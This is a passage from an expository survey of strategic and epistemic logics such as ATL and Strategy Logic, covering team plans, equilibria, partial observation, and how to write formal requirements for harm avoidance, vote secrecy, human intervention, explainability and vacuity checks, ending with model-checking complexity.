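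Suppose the alarm is off and the human presses reset. The alarm stays off, so the AI can infer that the human did not press toggle, and therefore knows that the human knows the alarm is off. But the human cannot rule out that the alarm was on before. If it was, the AI would have seen it go off without being able to tell whether the human had pressed reset or toggle, and after toggle the human would not know whether the alarm was off. So the human does not know that the AI knows that the human knows the alarm is off. If the alarm was off at the start, each further press of reset adds two levels of mutual knowledge, but no number of presses gives common knowledge.

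### Plans that a designer hands out

Many teams are given a plan rather than having to find one. *Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature* (Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg, 2022) studies teams whose designer works out a joint strategy in advance and gives each agent its part. The agents share a goal and cannot communicate while they act. "Nature" stands for everything they do not control, and it determines the outcome when their actions have more than one possible result.

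The designer has to know what the agents will be able to observe. Suppose Nature moves left or right, and only agent 1 sees which. Agent 1 must make the same move, and then agent 2 must copy it. If agent 2 can see agent 1's move, each agent can just copy the move it sees. If not, no plan guarantees success, even if agent 2 knows agent 1's whole strategy, because agent 1's move depends on Nature's, which agent 2 has not seen.

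By contrast, telling the agents each other's strategies does not appear to affect whether a successful plan exists. Gurov and colleagues, who credit the observation to Dietmar Berwanger, argue informally that the designer already knows all the strategies and can take them into account when writing each agent's part. The designer can therefore keep the full plan secret from the team without making it less effective.

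Each part may still have to depend on what teammates know. In the main example, two robots have to lift a cup of acid. After they grab it, their grip may be good or bad. If both squeeze, the grip becomes or stays good. They must then lift at the same moment, or the acid will spill. Robot 0 has a sensor that shows whether the grip is good, but robot 1 does not.

Robot 1 should squeeze while it is unsure of the grip and lift once it knows the grip is good. If the grip was good from the start, robot 0 knows this both before and after they squeeze, so a strategy based only on what it knows about the grip would make it do the same thing both times. But robot 0 has to squeeze while robot 1 is unsure and lift when robot 1 knows, so its strategy depends on what it knows about robot 1's knowledge.

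This does not show that the robots need to reason about each other, because a robot that can count its moves could grab, squeeze and lift, which works regardless of how good the first grip is. Gurov and colleagues prove that the knowledge-based strategies their method produces are equivalent to finite-memory strategies. Describing the memory as knowledge makes it easier to explain why an agent acts as it does and gives the designer a systematic way to search for a strategy.

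The search replaces the original game with a larger one in which the agents' knowledge is part of the state:

1. Describe the game as each agent sees it, leaving out the others' actions and observations.
2. For each agent, keep track of the set of states it considers possible after each action and observation.
3. Combine these sets into joint states, leaving out combinations that cannot occur.
4. Let each agent observe only its own set.

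In the new game, an agent that chooses based on its current observation is using its knowledge of the original game. Repeating the construction adds what each agent knows about the others' knowledge, and so on. For the cup, finding a winning strategy takes two rounds.

Gurov and colleagues prove that any winning joint strategy in the larger game gives one in the original, provided the goal is to reach certain states or stay within them and at least one agent can observe whether the team is in such a state. The converse can fail because the larger game may contain sequences of states that the original does not. The converse does hold if the agents' pooled knowledge always identifies the actual state.

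Under that condition, further rounds never lose a winning strategy found earlier, though each round can make the game exponentially larger. In some games, the construction eventually produces nothing new. For the cup, the third round gives a game with the same structure as the second, so the designer can stop there.

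## Reasoning about named strategies

Besides checking that a joint strategy works, a designer may want to know whether one agent could do better by abandoning its part, whether every robot could run the same program, or what an onlooker who knows the strategy could learn by watching. These questions are about a particular strategy, and ATL cannot refer to one. The formula ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured is true if the doctor has some successful strategy, but no other part of a formula can refer to that strategy.

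ATL cannot require agent 1 to keep p true while helping agent 2 reach q, even with nested modalities. In ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G(p ∧ ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩F q), agent 1 needs a strategy that keeps p true forever, but the inner modality lets agent 1 drop this strategy and choose a new one with agent 2, even if the new one makes p false.

### Variables for strategies

Strategy Logic solves this by giving strategies names. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it for games with two players. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011), by Mogavero, Murano, Perelli and Vardi, develops a version for any number of agents. It adds three operators to those for time:

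- ∃x φ: there is a strategy x such that φ holds.
- ∀x φ: φ holds for every strategy x.
- (a,x) φ: φ holds when agent a plays strategy x.

The operators ∃x and ∀x, which many papers write as ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and x, quantify over strategies. The binding operator (a,x) assigns strategy x to agent a, who follows it until another binding replaces it. Once every agent has a strategy, only one path can occur, and the temporal operators describe that path. In a system with two agents, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F φ becomes ∃x ∀y (1,x)(2,y) F φ.

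Two agents can also share a strategy. In the earlier carriage example, two robots can together move the carriage from position 0 to position 1, so ∃x ∃y (1,x)(2,y) F pos1 is true at 0. But suppose the designer wants to install the same program on both:

∃x (1,x)(2,x) F pos1

This is false. Strategies in plain Strategy Logic depend on the full history, which is the same for both robots, so the robots always choose the same action and the carriage never moves.

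### Nash equilibrium

A joint strategy for all the agents is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have goals γ₁ and γ₂, which they either achieve or do not. Then an equilibrium exists if this formula is true:

∃x₁ ∃x₂ (1,x₁)(2,x₂) [(∃y (1,y) γ₁ → γ₁) ∧ (∃y (2,y) γ₂ → γ₂)]

The first implication means that if agent 1 could achieve its goal by switching to some strategy y while agent 2 keeps x₂, then agent 1 already achieves its goal. The second is the same condition for agent 2.

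ATL cannot express this because ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ requires agent 1's strategy to work against everything agent 2 might do, not just x₂. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) notes that even ATL*, which lets temporal operators combine freely, cannot represent Nash equilibrium.

Some games have no equilibrium of this kind. Suppose robot 1 wants the carriage to be at 0 after the next step and robot 2 wants it to be somewhere else. Whatever they do, one of them fails but would have succeeded with its other action, so the formula is false. If each robot tossed a fair coin to decide whether to push, neither could improve its chances by changing its strategy, so game theorists would count this as an equilibrium. But the formula covers only deterministic strategies. *Reasoning about Strategies* (2016) notes this restriction for its own version.

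### Strategies under partial observation

Like ATEL, plain Strategy Logic lets an agent's strategy depend on things the agent cannot see. One way to fix this is to attach an observation o to the quantifier, so that ∃x^o ranges only over strategies that are uniform for an agent with that observation. *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information* (Maubert and Murano, 2018) adds knowledge operators to a logic of this kind. An agent that takes up a new strategy also takes up the observation attached to it, so the logic can describe a robot that loses a sensor or a program that gains access to hidden variables. What the agent knows depends on everything it has observed so far.

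Maubert and Murano also use a version of the equilibrium formula for designers who have a goal of their own. This version requires a joint strategy that meets the designer's goal and that no agent has a reason to abandon. For goals that do not mention knowledge, an agent that sees little can gain by switching strategies if and only if an agent that sees everything can. The other agents' strategies are fixed, so a switch leads to a different path, and an agent with perfect recall can follow that path by counting steps and taking the required action at each one.

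Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, leave the quantifier alone and express uniformity as a formula. Their logic allows temporal operators when only some agents have strategies, with ∀ and ∃ ranging over the paths that can then occur. It also has an operator (a,?), which releases agent a from its strategy. With did_a(α) again meaning that a has just done α, the condition is:

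unif_a = ∀G ⋁_α K_a ∀X did_a(α)

At every point on every path, there must be some action α that agent a knows it will do next. A doctor whose strategy is treat-A at state A and treat-B at state B fails this test, because at A she considers B possible, and at B she would act differently. The formula first releases all the other agents from their strategies, so that the test covers everything they might do.

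Knowing de dicto and de re that a strategy will cure the patient in one step can now be written as:

- De dicto: K_d ∃x (d,x)(unif_d ∧ ∀X cured)
- De re: ∃x K_d (d,x)(unif_d ∧ ∀X cured)

The first formula is true at state A and the second is false. They differ only in the order of the knowledge operator and the quantifier, as in Hintikka's formulas about the murderer.

The order of the strategy quantifier and the knowledge operator is not enough to separate de re from de dicto knowledge without the uniformity condition. In *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies*, an early extension of Strategy Logic with knowledge, Belardinelli (2014) describes a game in which one player secretly picks 0 or 1 and a second player wins by picking the other number. Belardinelli states that the second player knows de dicto but not de re how to win. But strategies in the paper may depend on the whole state,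 including the secret choice, so "pick the number the first player did not pick" is a single strategy that wins in both states the second player considers possible. The formula for de re knowledge is therefore true under the paper's definitions.

### What the nurse learns from the drug

Once a formula fixes the agents' strategies, its knowledge operators raise a further question: do the agents know which strategies are in play?

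Suppose the doctor can read the patient's disease on a chart, and her strategy is to give drug A for disease A and drug B for disease B. A nurse n sees which drug the doctor gives, but not the chart or whether the patient recovers. The model contains four histories, because the doctor can also give the wrong drug.

| Disease | Drug given | What the nurse sees | Follows the doctor's strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
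| A | A | drug A | yes |
| A | B | drug B | no |
| B | A | drug A | no |
| B | B | drug B | yes |

When the nurse sees drug A, she can rule out disease B if she knows the doctor's strategy. Otherwise, either disease is possible.

Maubert and Murano distinguish two semantics for knowledge:

- Uninformed: K_a φ is true after a history h if φ is true after every history that looks the same to a as h.
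- Informed: K_a φ is true after h if φ is true after every such history in which the agents have followed the strategies in play.

All the epistemic extensions of ATL and Strategy Logic that Maubert and Murano knew of used the uninformed semantics. Research on constructing joint strategies from requirements about knowledge used the informed semantics, often implicitly. Its goal was to find strategies that make a formula true in the system containing only the runs those strategies produce. The definition of implementing a knowledge-based program also uses the informed semantics.

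Either can be right. Agents that cooperate and can communicate may tell each other their strategies, while the components of a distributed system often receive only their own.

Under the uninformed semantics, a nurse with perfect recall can know that the patient will be cured, but no longer know it once it has happened. This odd result can arise when a formula about knowledge also refers to the strategies in play. The histories that the nurse considers possible do not depend on these strategies, but the formula's future operators range only over futures in which the doctor follows hers. Just before the treatment, K_n ∀X cured is true, because the doctor's strategy cures the patient whichever disease it is. After the nurse has seen drug A, K_n cured is false, because she considers it possible that a patient with disease B got the wrong drug.

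A designer can avoid this by releasing the doctor from her strategy inside the knowledge operator. The formula K_n (d,?) ∀X cured is false before the treatment too, because the doctor might give the wrong drug.

Under the uninformed semantics, agents do not know their own strategies, so they may consider histories possible in which they acted differently. Maubert and Murano explain, crediting an observation by Puchala, that an agent with perfect recall can get this knowledge by remembering its own actions. Suppose two histories look the same to agent a, including its own actions, and a has followed a uniform strategy s in one of them. At each step the histories so far look the same to a, so s prescribes the same action in both. Since a took the same action in both, it has followed s in the other history too. The argument assumes that a never changes its strategy or its observation.

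Remembering another agent's actions does not have the same effect. The nurse remembers seeing the doctor give drug A, but the doctor's choice depends on a chart the nurse cannot see.

### Treating a strategy as an agent

Huang and van der Meyden let a designer choose, for each formula, whose strategies to include when evaluating what an agent knows. They use the large system described earlier, in which every state also records the strategy each agent is using. They add an "agent" σ(d) that performs no actions and whose local state is the doctor's strategy. This agent can belong to a group in the operator for distributed knowledge. D_{n,σ(d)} φ is true if φ holds at every point where the nurse's local state and the doctor's strategy are the same as now.

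Let had-A mean that the patient had disease A. After the nurse has seen drug A, this formula is true:

¬K_n had-A ∧ D_{n,σ(d)} had-A

The nurse does not know the disease, but could deduce it if she also knew the doctor's strategy. If the doctor's strategy were to give everyone drug A, she would learn nothing about the disease from knowing it. To include an agent's own strategy in its knowledge, the designer writes D_{n,σ(n)}.

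A different formula means that the nurse actually knows which strategy the doctor is using:

∃x (e_σ(d)(x) ∧ K_n e_σ(d)(x))

Here x stands for a state of the large system, and e_σ(d)(x) is true if the doctor's current strategy is the same as in x.

Huang and van der Meyden give an example from cryptography. A device encrypts a one-bit secret with a one-bit key and sends the result over a public channel. It can combine the secret with either the key or the key's opposite, using exclusive or (which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ). If it always uses the key, an eavesdropper who does not know the key learns nothing about the secret. If it instead uses the key when the key is 0 and its opposite when the key is 1, it always combines the secret with 0, which leaves the secret unchanged. An eavesdropper who knows the device follows this second strategy can read the secret from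 the channel, while one who considers both strategies possible still learns nothing about it. A virus in the device might use such a strategy to leak the secret to an attacker who knows the strategy.

The same notation can express ability. Let e be an agent that sees the whole state of the original model but not the strategies. If every state can be a starting state, the doctor's ability to cure the patient in one step becomes:

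- Objective: ¬K_e ¬D_{e,σ(d)} X cured
- Subjective: ¬K_e ¬D_{d,σ(d)} X cured

The prefix ¬K_e ¬ means "at some point with the same state". The agents may have different strategies at that point, so the prefix works as a choice of strategy. The rest of the formula requires that either someone who sees the whole state or the doctor can tell that the strategy works.

A group can likewise have common knowledge that a particular plan works:

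∃x C_A(e_σ(A)(x) → γ)

Constructive Strategic Logic needed a special knowledge operator to express that a group A has common knowledge that γ holds if A plays the joint strategy recorded in x. Huang and van der Meyden sketch a translation that expresses this using ordinary knowledge about a named strategy.

*A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) also treats strategies as agents to express Nash equilibrium for numerical payoffs. K_σ(2) φ means that φ is true in every run where agent 2 uses its current strategy. Agent 1's strategy is therefore a best response if agent 1 gets some payoff v and K_σ(2)(agent 1's payoff is at most v) holds. The agents are in equilibrium if each plays a best response to the other.

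### Partial observation as a comparison of runs

Checking that a strategy is uniform means comparing runs that look the same to the agent. A hyperproperty is a requirement that compares several runs, for example that two runs differing only in a secret must look the same to an outsider. In *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) prove that two extensions of Strategy Logic are equivalent, apart from one restriction on their formulas. One attaches observations to its quantifiers, as in ∃x^o. The other, Hyper Strategy Logic, lets strategies depend on the whole state but can compare paths that result from different joint strategies.

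For example, suppose an agent m chooses the patient's disease at admission. A designer might ask whether the doctor has a strategy that always cures at least as soon as any other would:

∃x ∀y ∀z (¬cured₂ U cured₁) [path 1: d plays x, m plays z; path 2: d plays y, m plays z]

The subscripts show which path each proposition describes. The formula is true if the doctor can see the disease, because she can give the right treatment at once. For a doctor who needs a test, the formula would be false if x had to be uniform, because testing first is slower than a lucky guess, and any guess is slower than the opposite guess when the patient has the other disease.

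To translate partial observation into Hyper Strategy Logic, Beutner and Finkbeiner replace ∃x^o φ with ∃x (ii_o(x) ∧ φ), where ii_o(x) expresses that x is uniform for observation o. The formula ii_o(x) takes any two paths on which an agent plays x and requires:

(X same-action) W ¬look-same

W is a weak "until", which allows the paths to look the same forever. The agent must take the same action on both paths as long as they look the same. In the doctor's case, suppose the patient has disease A on one path and disease B on the other. The paths look the same until she reads a test result, so her first action at the bedside must be the same on both. If she tests, RA and RB look different, and from then on she may act differently on the two paths.

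For this translation, every state needs a distinct set of true propositions, which must also record the agents' latest actions. Any model can be converted to this form.

The translation in the other direction runs several copies of the system side by side, one for each path in the formula. Each agent is replaced by a separate agent in each copy, which sees only that copy, so its actions cannot depend on the other paths. If the original formula uses one strategy on two paths, the translation uses two strategies and requires them to choose the same action after the same history. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of paths. The doctor's original model has six states, so comparing two paths can take 36 states and comparing three can take 216.

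The equivalence does not cover formulas with strategy quantifiers inside temporal operators, such as "at every moment, the doctor has a strategy that cures the patient". Neither logic has a knowledge operator, so the result concerns strategies that depend only on what agents can observe and does not cover formulas like K_n had-A.

With these translations, a tool or a decidable case found for one logic might also be useful for the other. Model checking remains undecidable in general for both logics. Beutner and Finkbeiner leave for future work how well existing tools for partial observation perform on translated problems, and whether the known decidable cases of Hyper Strategy Logic correspond to useful cases of partial observation.

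## Writing requirements for safety, secrecy and human intervention

A hospital might require that an automatic drug pump "cannot harm a patient". Whoever writes this as a formula must decide whether it means that harm never happens, that the pump cannot force harm, or that somebody can prevent it. The three formulas differ in strength, so a system can satisfy one and fail another.

### Four readings of "cannot cause harm"

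Let h be the harm, a the agent that must not cause it, and o an overseer other than a. As before, IR marks strategies with perfect information and iR marks uniform strategies, both with perfect recall. Here iR uses the subjective clause. The last column gives each formula's value at Start in the robber's model, where a is the robber, o is the guard and h is the opening of the vault.

| Reading | Formula | Meaning | Robber at Start |
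|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | ∀G ¬h | no run reaches h | false |
| Preventable | ⟨⟨o⟩⟩G ¬h | o has a strategy that keeps h from ever happening | false |
| Unenforceable | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩_IR F h | a has no strategy that guarantees h, even if it sees everything | false |
| No known method | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩_iR F h | a has no uniform strategy that it knows will bring about h | true |

Each reading implies the one below it:

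- If h is unreachable, it is preventable, because no run reaches h whatever strategy o follows.
- If h is preventable, it is unenforceable. Suppose o had a strategy that keeps h from happening and a had one that guarantees h. If both followed their strategies, at least one run would result, since every agent always has an available action. On that run h would both happen and never happen.
- If h is unenforceable, a knows no method for it. A method that a knows to work succeeds from every state that a considers possible. The actual state is one of these, so the method would be a strategy that guarantees h.

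If h is unreachable, agent a cannot enforce it, whether or not there is an overseer. If a had a strategy that guarantees h, at least one run would follow it, and that run would reach h.

The robber does not know how to open the vault, but he will open it if he guesses the code correctly. If the guard picks the code at random, the robber has a one in two chance of guessing a code of one binary digit and about a one in a million chance of guessing a code of 20. The formula is true in both cases, so a designer cannot use it to judge how safe the vault is.

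Ignorance can even make harm more likely. Suppose a doctor cannot tell whether a patient has disease A or disease B. There is no treatment that she knows will harm the patient at the next step, so the formula saying that she "cannot" harm the patient at once is true, yet she does so whenever she guesses wrong. Once she learns which disease it is, accidents become less likely, but the formula becomes false because she now knows which treatment would be harmful. Requiring that an agent know no way to cause harm makes sense against deliberate harm, such as theft, but not against accidents.

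A designer also has to choose the states at which the formula must hold. Suppose a patient cannot open the drug cabinet and so cannot take an overdose. If a nurse later leaves the cabinet unlocked, he can. The formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩_IR F h is true at the start of this story but not later. Requiring it at every reachable state, with ∀G in front, goes too far. F includes the present, so wherever h has already happened, a trivially has a strategy for F h. The requirement would therefore be equivalent to ∀G ¬h. This version avoids the problem:

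∀G(¬h → ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩_IR F h)

It means that, as long as the harm has not happened, a cannot force it.

### A logic of inability

*A Logic of Inability* (Shanxia Wang, 2026) studies statements about what a group cannot do. It uses Coalition Logic, the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X. It writes Iab_C φ for ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, meaning that group C cannot ensure φ at the next step. That is, for every joint action of C, the other agents have a response after which φ is false. The new symbol adds no expressive power, but it makes the laws of inability easier to state. In the table, C and D are groups, and Agt is the group of all agents.

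| Formula | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Iab_D φ → Iab_C φ, if D includes C | yes | a larger group can do whatever a smaller one can |
| Iab_C φ ∧ Iab_D φ → Iab_{C∪D} φ | no | φ may need an action from each group |
| Iab_C(φ ∨ ψ) → Iab_C φ ∧ Iab_C ψ | yes | ensuring φ or ensuring ψ would ensure "φ or ψ" |
| Iab_C φ ∧ Iab_C ψ → Iab_C(φ ∨ ψ) | no | C may force "φ or ψ" while others decide which |
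| Iab_C φ → ⟨⟨Agt∖C⟩⟩X ¬φ | no | the others may have no single action that prevents φ |
| Iab_Agt φ ↔ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ | yes | if no combination of actions leads to φ, φ is certain to be false |

The invalid formulas correspond to mistakes a tester might make. A tester who checks each agent alone can miss harm that two agents can cause together, and one who checks each harm alone can miss an agent that can force one of two harms without being able to choose which. For example, someone who cuts a hospital's power might be sure that either the ventilators or the dialysis machines will fail, while an engineer's response determines which.

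As with the two robots and their carriage, a group may be unable to enforce an outcome φ even though its opponents are unable to prevent it. Wang proves this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show heads or tails at the same moment, so neither can determine whether the coins match. If harm happens only when the coins match, player 1 cannot enforce it, but player 2 cannot prevent it either. A group is unable to enforce φ if, for each of its joint actions, its opponents have some response that avoids φ. To be able to prevent φ, the opponents need a single joint action that avoids φ whatever the group does.

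Wang suggests the formula Iab harm for AI safety but warns that it is not a complete safety guarantee, since some combinations of actions may still lead to harm. Neither this formula nor the statement that harm is not occurring now implies the other, although the paper calls the formula stronger. Wang notes elsewhere in the paper that φ may be true now even though the group cannot ensure it at the next step.

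The logic covers only one step and assumes perfect information. A robot two steps from a ledge cannot fall at the next step, but it may be able to soon after. At least one law also fails for subjective ability. Suppose a doctor knows that her patient has disease A and can cure it at once, while a nurse thinks the disease may be incurable. The doctor has the subjective ability to cure the patient, but the group of doctor and nurse does not, because every member would have to know that the plan works. So a designer who has shown that a group lacks a subjective ability still has to check whether any of its members have it.

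### Keeping a vote secret

A secrecy requirement limits what somebody can find out, so its formula needs a knowledge operator. Jamroga formalizes the requirement that a voting system cannot reveal how voter v voted, refining the formula in several steps. In these formulas, voted_c means that v voted for candidate c, and coerc is a coercer who wants to know how v voted.

1. ∀G ⋀_c ¬K_coerc voted_c: the coercer never knows of any candidate that v voted for that candidate.
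2. ¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩F ⋁_c revealed_c: the system has no strategy that is sure to reveal the vote.
3. ¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩F K_coerc(⋁_c voted_c): the same, with the coercer's knowledge in place of the undefined word "revealed".
4. ¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩F 𝕂_coerc⟨⟨coerc⟩⟩F K_coerc(⋁_c voted_c): the system cannot even bring the coercer to know how to find out.

The last refinement deals with a system that publishes the vote somewhere the coercer has not yet looked, so he knows how to learn the vote even though he does not know it.

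The formulas that contain K_coerc(⋁_c voted_c) need a correction. This subformula means that the coercer knows that v voted for somebody, which he may learn by watching her leave the polling station. The intended meaning is that he knows which candidate she voted for, which is written ⋁_c K_coerc voted_c.

Even with this correction, a system that publishes every vote when a server crashes can satisfy the formulas that begin with ¬⟨⟨system⟩⟩, provided that it cannot make the server crash. The formula that begins with ∀G rules out such accidental leaks, but it may be too strong for a real election, because a unanimous result reveals how everybody voted. *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) analyses an election with two voters and therefore adds to its secrecy formula the condition that they voted differently.

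Even if the coercer can never learn the vote, a threat may work on a voter who does not know this. Jamroga adds K_v ("the voter knows that") in front of the secrecy condition, so that the voter need not worry about blackmail. With K_coerc K_v in front, the coercer also knows that the voter knows, and so knows that blackmail is pointless. Common knowledge between them covers every further level of knowledge about each other's knowledge.

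So far the voter has not helped the coercer. She might do so for money or out of fear, and coercion resistance is the requirement that she cannot prove her vote to him even then. With the knowledge operator in the corrected place, Jamroga's formula is:

¬⟨⟨v, coerc⟩⟩F ⋁_c K_coerc voted_c

A weaker version puts distributed constructive knowledge, 𝔻_{v,coerc}, between the negation and the ability modality. The voter and coercer may then have a joint strategy for proving the vote, as long as they could not identify it by pooling what they know.

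*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (2026) adopts a definition by Küsters and colleagues that instead requires the voter to have an ability. The coercer orders her to follow his instructions blindly. The system is coercion-resistant only if she has a counter-strategy that achieves her own goal with overwhelming probability, without his being able to check whether she obeyed. Leaving out the probability, we could write this for each candidate c as:

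⟨⟨v⟩⟩(F voted_c ∧ G ¬K_coerc disobeyed)

The two definitions give different results if the coercer orders the voter to stay at home and watches the polling station. If the ballots are secret, he cannot learn that she voted for any particular candidate, so Jamroga's formula is true. But she cannot vote without him noticing, so she has no counter-strategy.

*Knowledge and Security* (2013) describes a related requirement, receipt-freeness, which means roughly that a voter cannot prove to a potential coercer that she voted in a particular way. It calls coercion resistance slightly stronger. Jamroga argues that Constructive Strategic Logic cannot express receipt-freeness because it has no operator for receiving new information. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) avoids this problem by changing the model instead of the language. It defines a system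 as receipt-free if it is coercion-resistant against coercers who cannot send the voter messages, though she can still send them messages, which serve as receipts. By this definition, every coercion-resistant system is receipt-free.

### Stopping an agent in time

A requirement about human intervention can fail because the operator lacks a way to stop the agent, does not know when to stop it, or does not know how. Suppose a doctor o supervises drug pumps. A pump loads a drug and gives it at the next step unless she stops it. Let wrong mean that a pump has loaded a drug that does not match its patient's disease, and let stopped mean that this pump has stopped. The designer can write:

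- ∀G(wrong → ⟨⟨o⟩⟩X stopped): whenever a drug is wrong, the doctor has an action that stops the pump.
- ∀G(wrong → K_o wrong): whenever a drug is wrong, she knows it.
- ∀G(wrong → 𝕂_o⟨⟨o⟩⟩X stopped): whenever a drug is wrong, she knows of a particular action that it stops the pump.

The first formula uses objective ability and does not imply either of the others.

| Situation when a drug is wrong | Can stop it | Knows when | Knows how |
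|---|---|---|---|
| One pump with a stop button; she does not know the disease | yes | no | yes |
| Two pumps with separate buttons; an alarm does not show which drug is wrong, and she has time to press only one button | yes | yes | no |
| One pump with a stop button; a display shows the test result | yes | yes | yes |

With two pumps, the doctor knows that one of the buttons will work but not which, just as when she had to choose between two treatments. With one pump and no test result, she could avoid all harm by stopping every dose, but then nobody would get treated. If the hospital also forbids her to stop a correct dose, the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle applies, and she must know that the drug is wrong before she presses the button.

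The full requirement is therefore:

∀G(wrong → K_o wrong ∧ 𝕂_o⟨⟨o⟩⟩X stopped)

A test result that the doctor saw earlier counts here only if it is still on the display or the model includes it in her local state.

The operator ∀G matters because the pump may change what the doctor can do. Without ∀G, she would only need to have a strategy at the start for stopping the pump, and she might have to use it immediately, before anything has gone wrong. A pump that could later disable the button would still meet this requirement. Ability means success whatever the other agents do, so requiring it at every dangerous moment rules out such a pump.

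The pump might also control what the doctor sees. A designer could require that it have no strategy for hiding a fault:

¬⟨⟨pump⟩⟩F(wrong ∧ ¬K_o wrong)

But this allows faults that go unnoticed by chance. The condition that she always knows when a drug is wrong is stronger.

If stopping takes several steps, X is too strict. F is too lenient, because the pump might harm the patient before it stops. The designer can instead require 𝕂_o⟨⟨o⟩⟩ ¬harmed U (stopped ∧ ¬harmed), so that o knows how to stop the pump before any harm happens.

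### Explaining a refusal

Some requirements concern what a person learns after a decision rather than what anyone can bring about. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) describes an applicant who repeatedly applies for a job. In each round, the applicant submits a field of work and a gender, and the recruiter simultaneously fixes a preference for both. The applicant gets an offer if the submission matches the preference. The applicant sees the preference afterwards in one version of the system but not in the other.

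The applicant can enforce the same outcomes in both versions, and cannot guarantee an offer in either. The versions differ in what a rejected applicant knows. Suppose she applied for an IT job when the recruiter wanted somebody for sales. If she sees what the recruiter wanted, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If she doesn't, the recruiter might, as far as she knows, have wanted an accountant, so she knows only that she should have done something differently.

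To express this, Finkbeiner and Siber add an operator for statements about what might have happened. The formula φ ◇→_a ψ roughly means that, among the runs most similar to the actual one on which φ is true, ψ is true on at least one. The subscript is there because agents may differ in which runs they regard as similar. Internal counterfactual explainability is the requirement:

G(¬offer → ⋁_{α,β} K_a((α ∧ β) ◇→_a offer))

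Here α and β range over the applicant's attributes and their negations. Whenever applicant a gets no offer, there must be particular attributes with which a knows that an offer might have followed. Finkbeiner and Siber also define three variants:

- Weak: a knows that some attributes might have led to an offer, but perhaps not which. The knowledge operator now stands in front of the disjunction.
- General: α and β may also describe the recruiter's preference. If the applicant cannot qualify as an accountant, "the recruiter might have wanted sales" still counts as an explanation.
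- External: the recruiter, instead of the applicant, knows which of the applicant's attributes might have led to an offer.

The internal requirement is strictly stronger than the weak and general ones. A designer can strengthen it further by excluding runs on which the applicant's gender is different. This rules out the explanation "You might have got the job as a man", which the applicant cannot act on.

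### Requirements that are true for the wrong reason

If every applicant gets an offer, the system meets all these explainability requirements without explaining anything. The requirements are vacuously true because their condition, ¬offer, never holds. The requirement for stopping the pump is also vacuously true if the model contains no state where wrong is true, perhaps because the designer forgot to include faults.

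As a simple test, the designer can replace the part after the arrow with "false". If the resulting formula, ∀G(wrong → false), is also true, the doctor's knowledge and abilities made no difference to the result. Equivalently, the designer can check that ∃F wrong is true. For the secrecy formulas, the designer can check that v can vote for each candidate c, written ∃F voted_c. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) is part of a line of research on detecting vacuity automatically in temporal logics.

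Counterfactuals can be vacuous too. Finkbeiner and Siber's logic includes a second operator, "would", which roughly requires ψ on all the most similar runs where φ is true. If there are no such runs, the "would" statement is true and the "might" statement is false. If the internal requirement used "would", every system would count as explainable, because the pairs α and β include contradictions such as "applied for sales and did not apply for sales". No run satisfies these, so every applicant would "know" that they would have led to an offer.

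An ability can be vacuous because the outcome is inevitable. If the pump always stops by itself, ⟨⟨o⟩⟩F stopped is true even if the doctor has no button. Jamroga notes that most philosophical logics of "seeing to it that" reject the idea that an agent brings about what would happen anyway. In ATL, a designer can add the condition that the outcome is not already certain:

⟨⟨o⟩⟩F stopped ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F stopped

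A claim that an agent cannot do something may be true only because the model is incomplete. If the designer left out the action an agent could use to cause harm, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F h and ∀G ¬h are both true. Checking ∃F h does not reveal the omission, because ∃F h is also false in a system that really is safe. The designer can instead put a known fault into the model and check that the requirement fails. For example, the intervention formula should become false when the doctor's stop button is removed, and the secrecy formula should become false when the coercer can see the ballot. If either stays true, the formula or the model does not represent what the designer meant.

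## Which questions can be decided, and at what cost

A fast algorithm exists for checking requirements written in ATL when agents have perfect information. When agents must act on what they observe, checking takes far more computation, and for groups with perfect recall the problem is undecidable.

### Working backwards from the goal

With perfect information, the algorithm finds all the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true:

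1. Start with the set of states where φ is true.
2. Add every state at which group A has a joint action that leads into the set whatever the other agents do.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

For ⟨⟨d⟩⟩F cured in the doctor's model, the set starts with the state Cured. The first round adds A and B, because treat-A leads from A to Cured and treat-B leads from B to Cured. The second adds RA and RB, from which the doctor returns to A or B. The third adds nothing, so the formula is false only at Harmed.

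For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, the algorithm starts with the states where φ is true and repeatedly removes those where A has no joint action that guarantees the next state is in the set. For "until", it works the same way as for F, except that it adds only states where the left-hand formula is true. It evaluates nested modalities from the innermost outward, treating each result as a basic proposition.

With an efficient implementation, the running time is at most proportional to the number of transitions in the model times the number of subformulas in the formula. CTL, which has no ability modality, has a bound of the same form, but Jamroga points out that a model with several agents has a transition for every combination of their actions. Ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations at every state. The running time is therefore exponential in the number of agents, even if the number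 of states stays the same.

Combined goals such as ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F clean ∧ F delivered) belong to ATL* and are harder to check. Checking takes polynomial memory if strategies are memoryless. With perfect recall it can take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

### Why uniform strategies need another method

The backward algorithm adds A to its set because treat-A works there, and B because treat-B works there, without comparing the two choices. A uniform memoryless strategy has to make the same choice at both. Choosing an action at one state fixes the choice at every state that looks the same to the agent, including states the algorithm has already processed or not yet reached. The fixpoint laws fail for the same reason.

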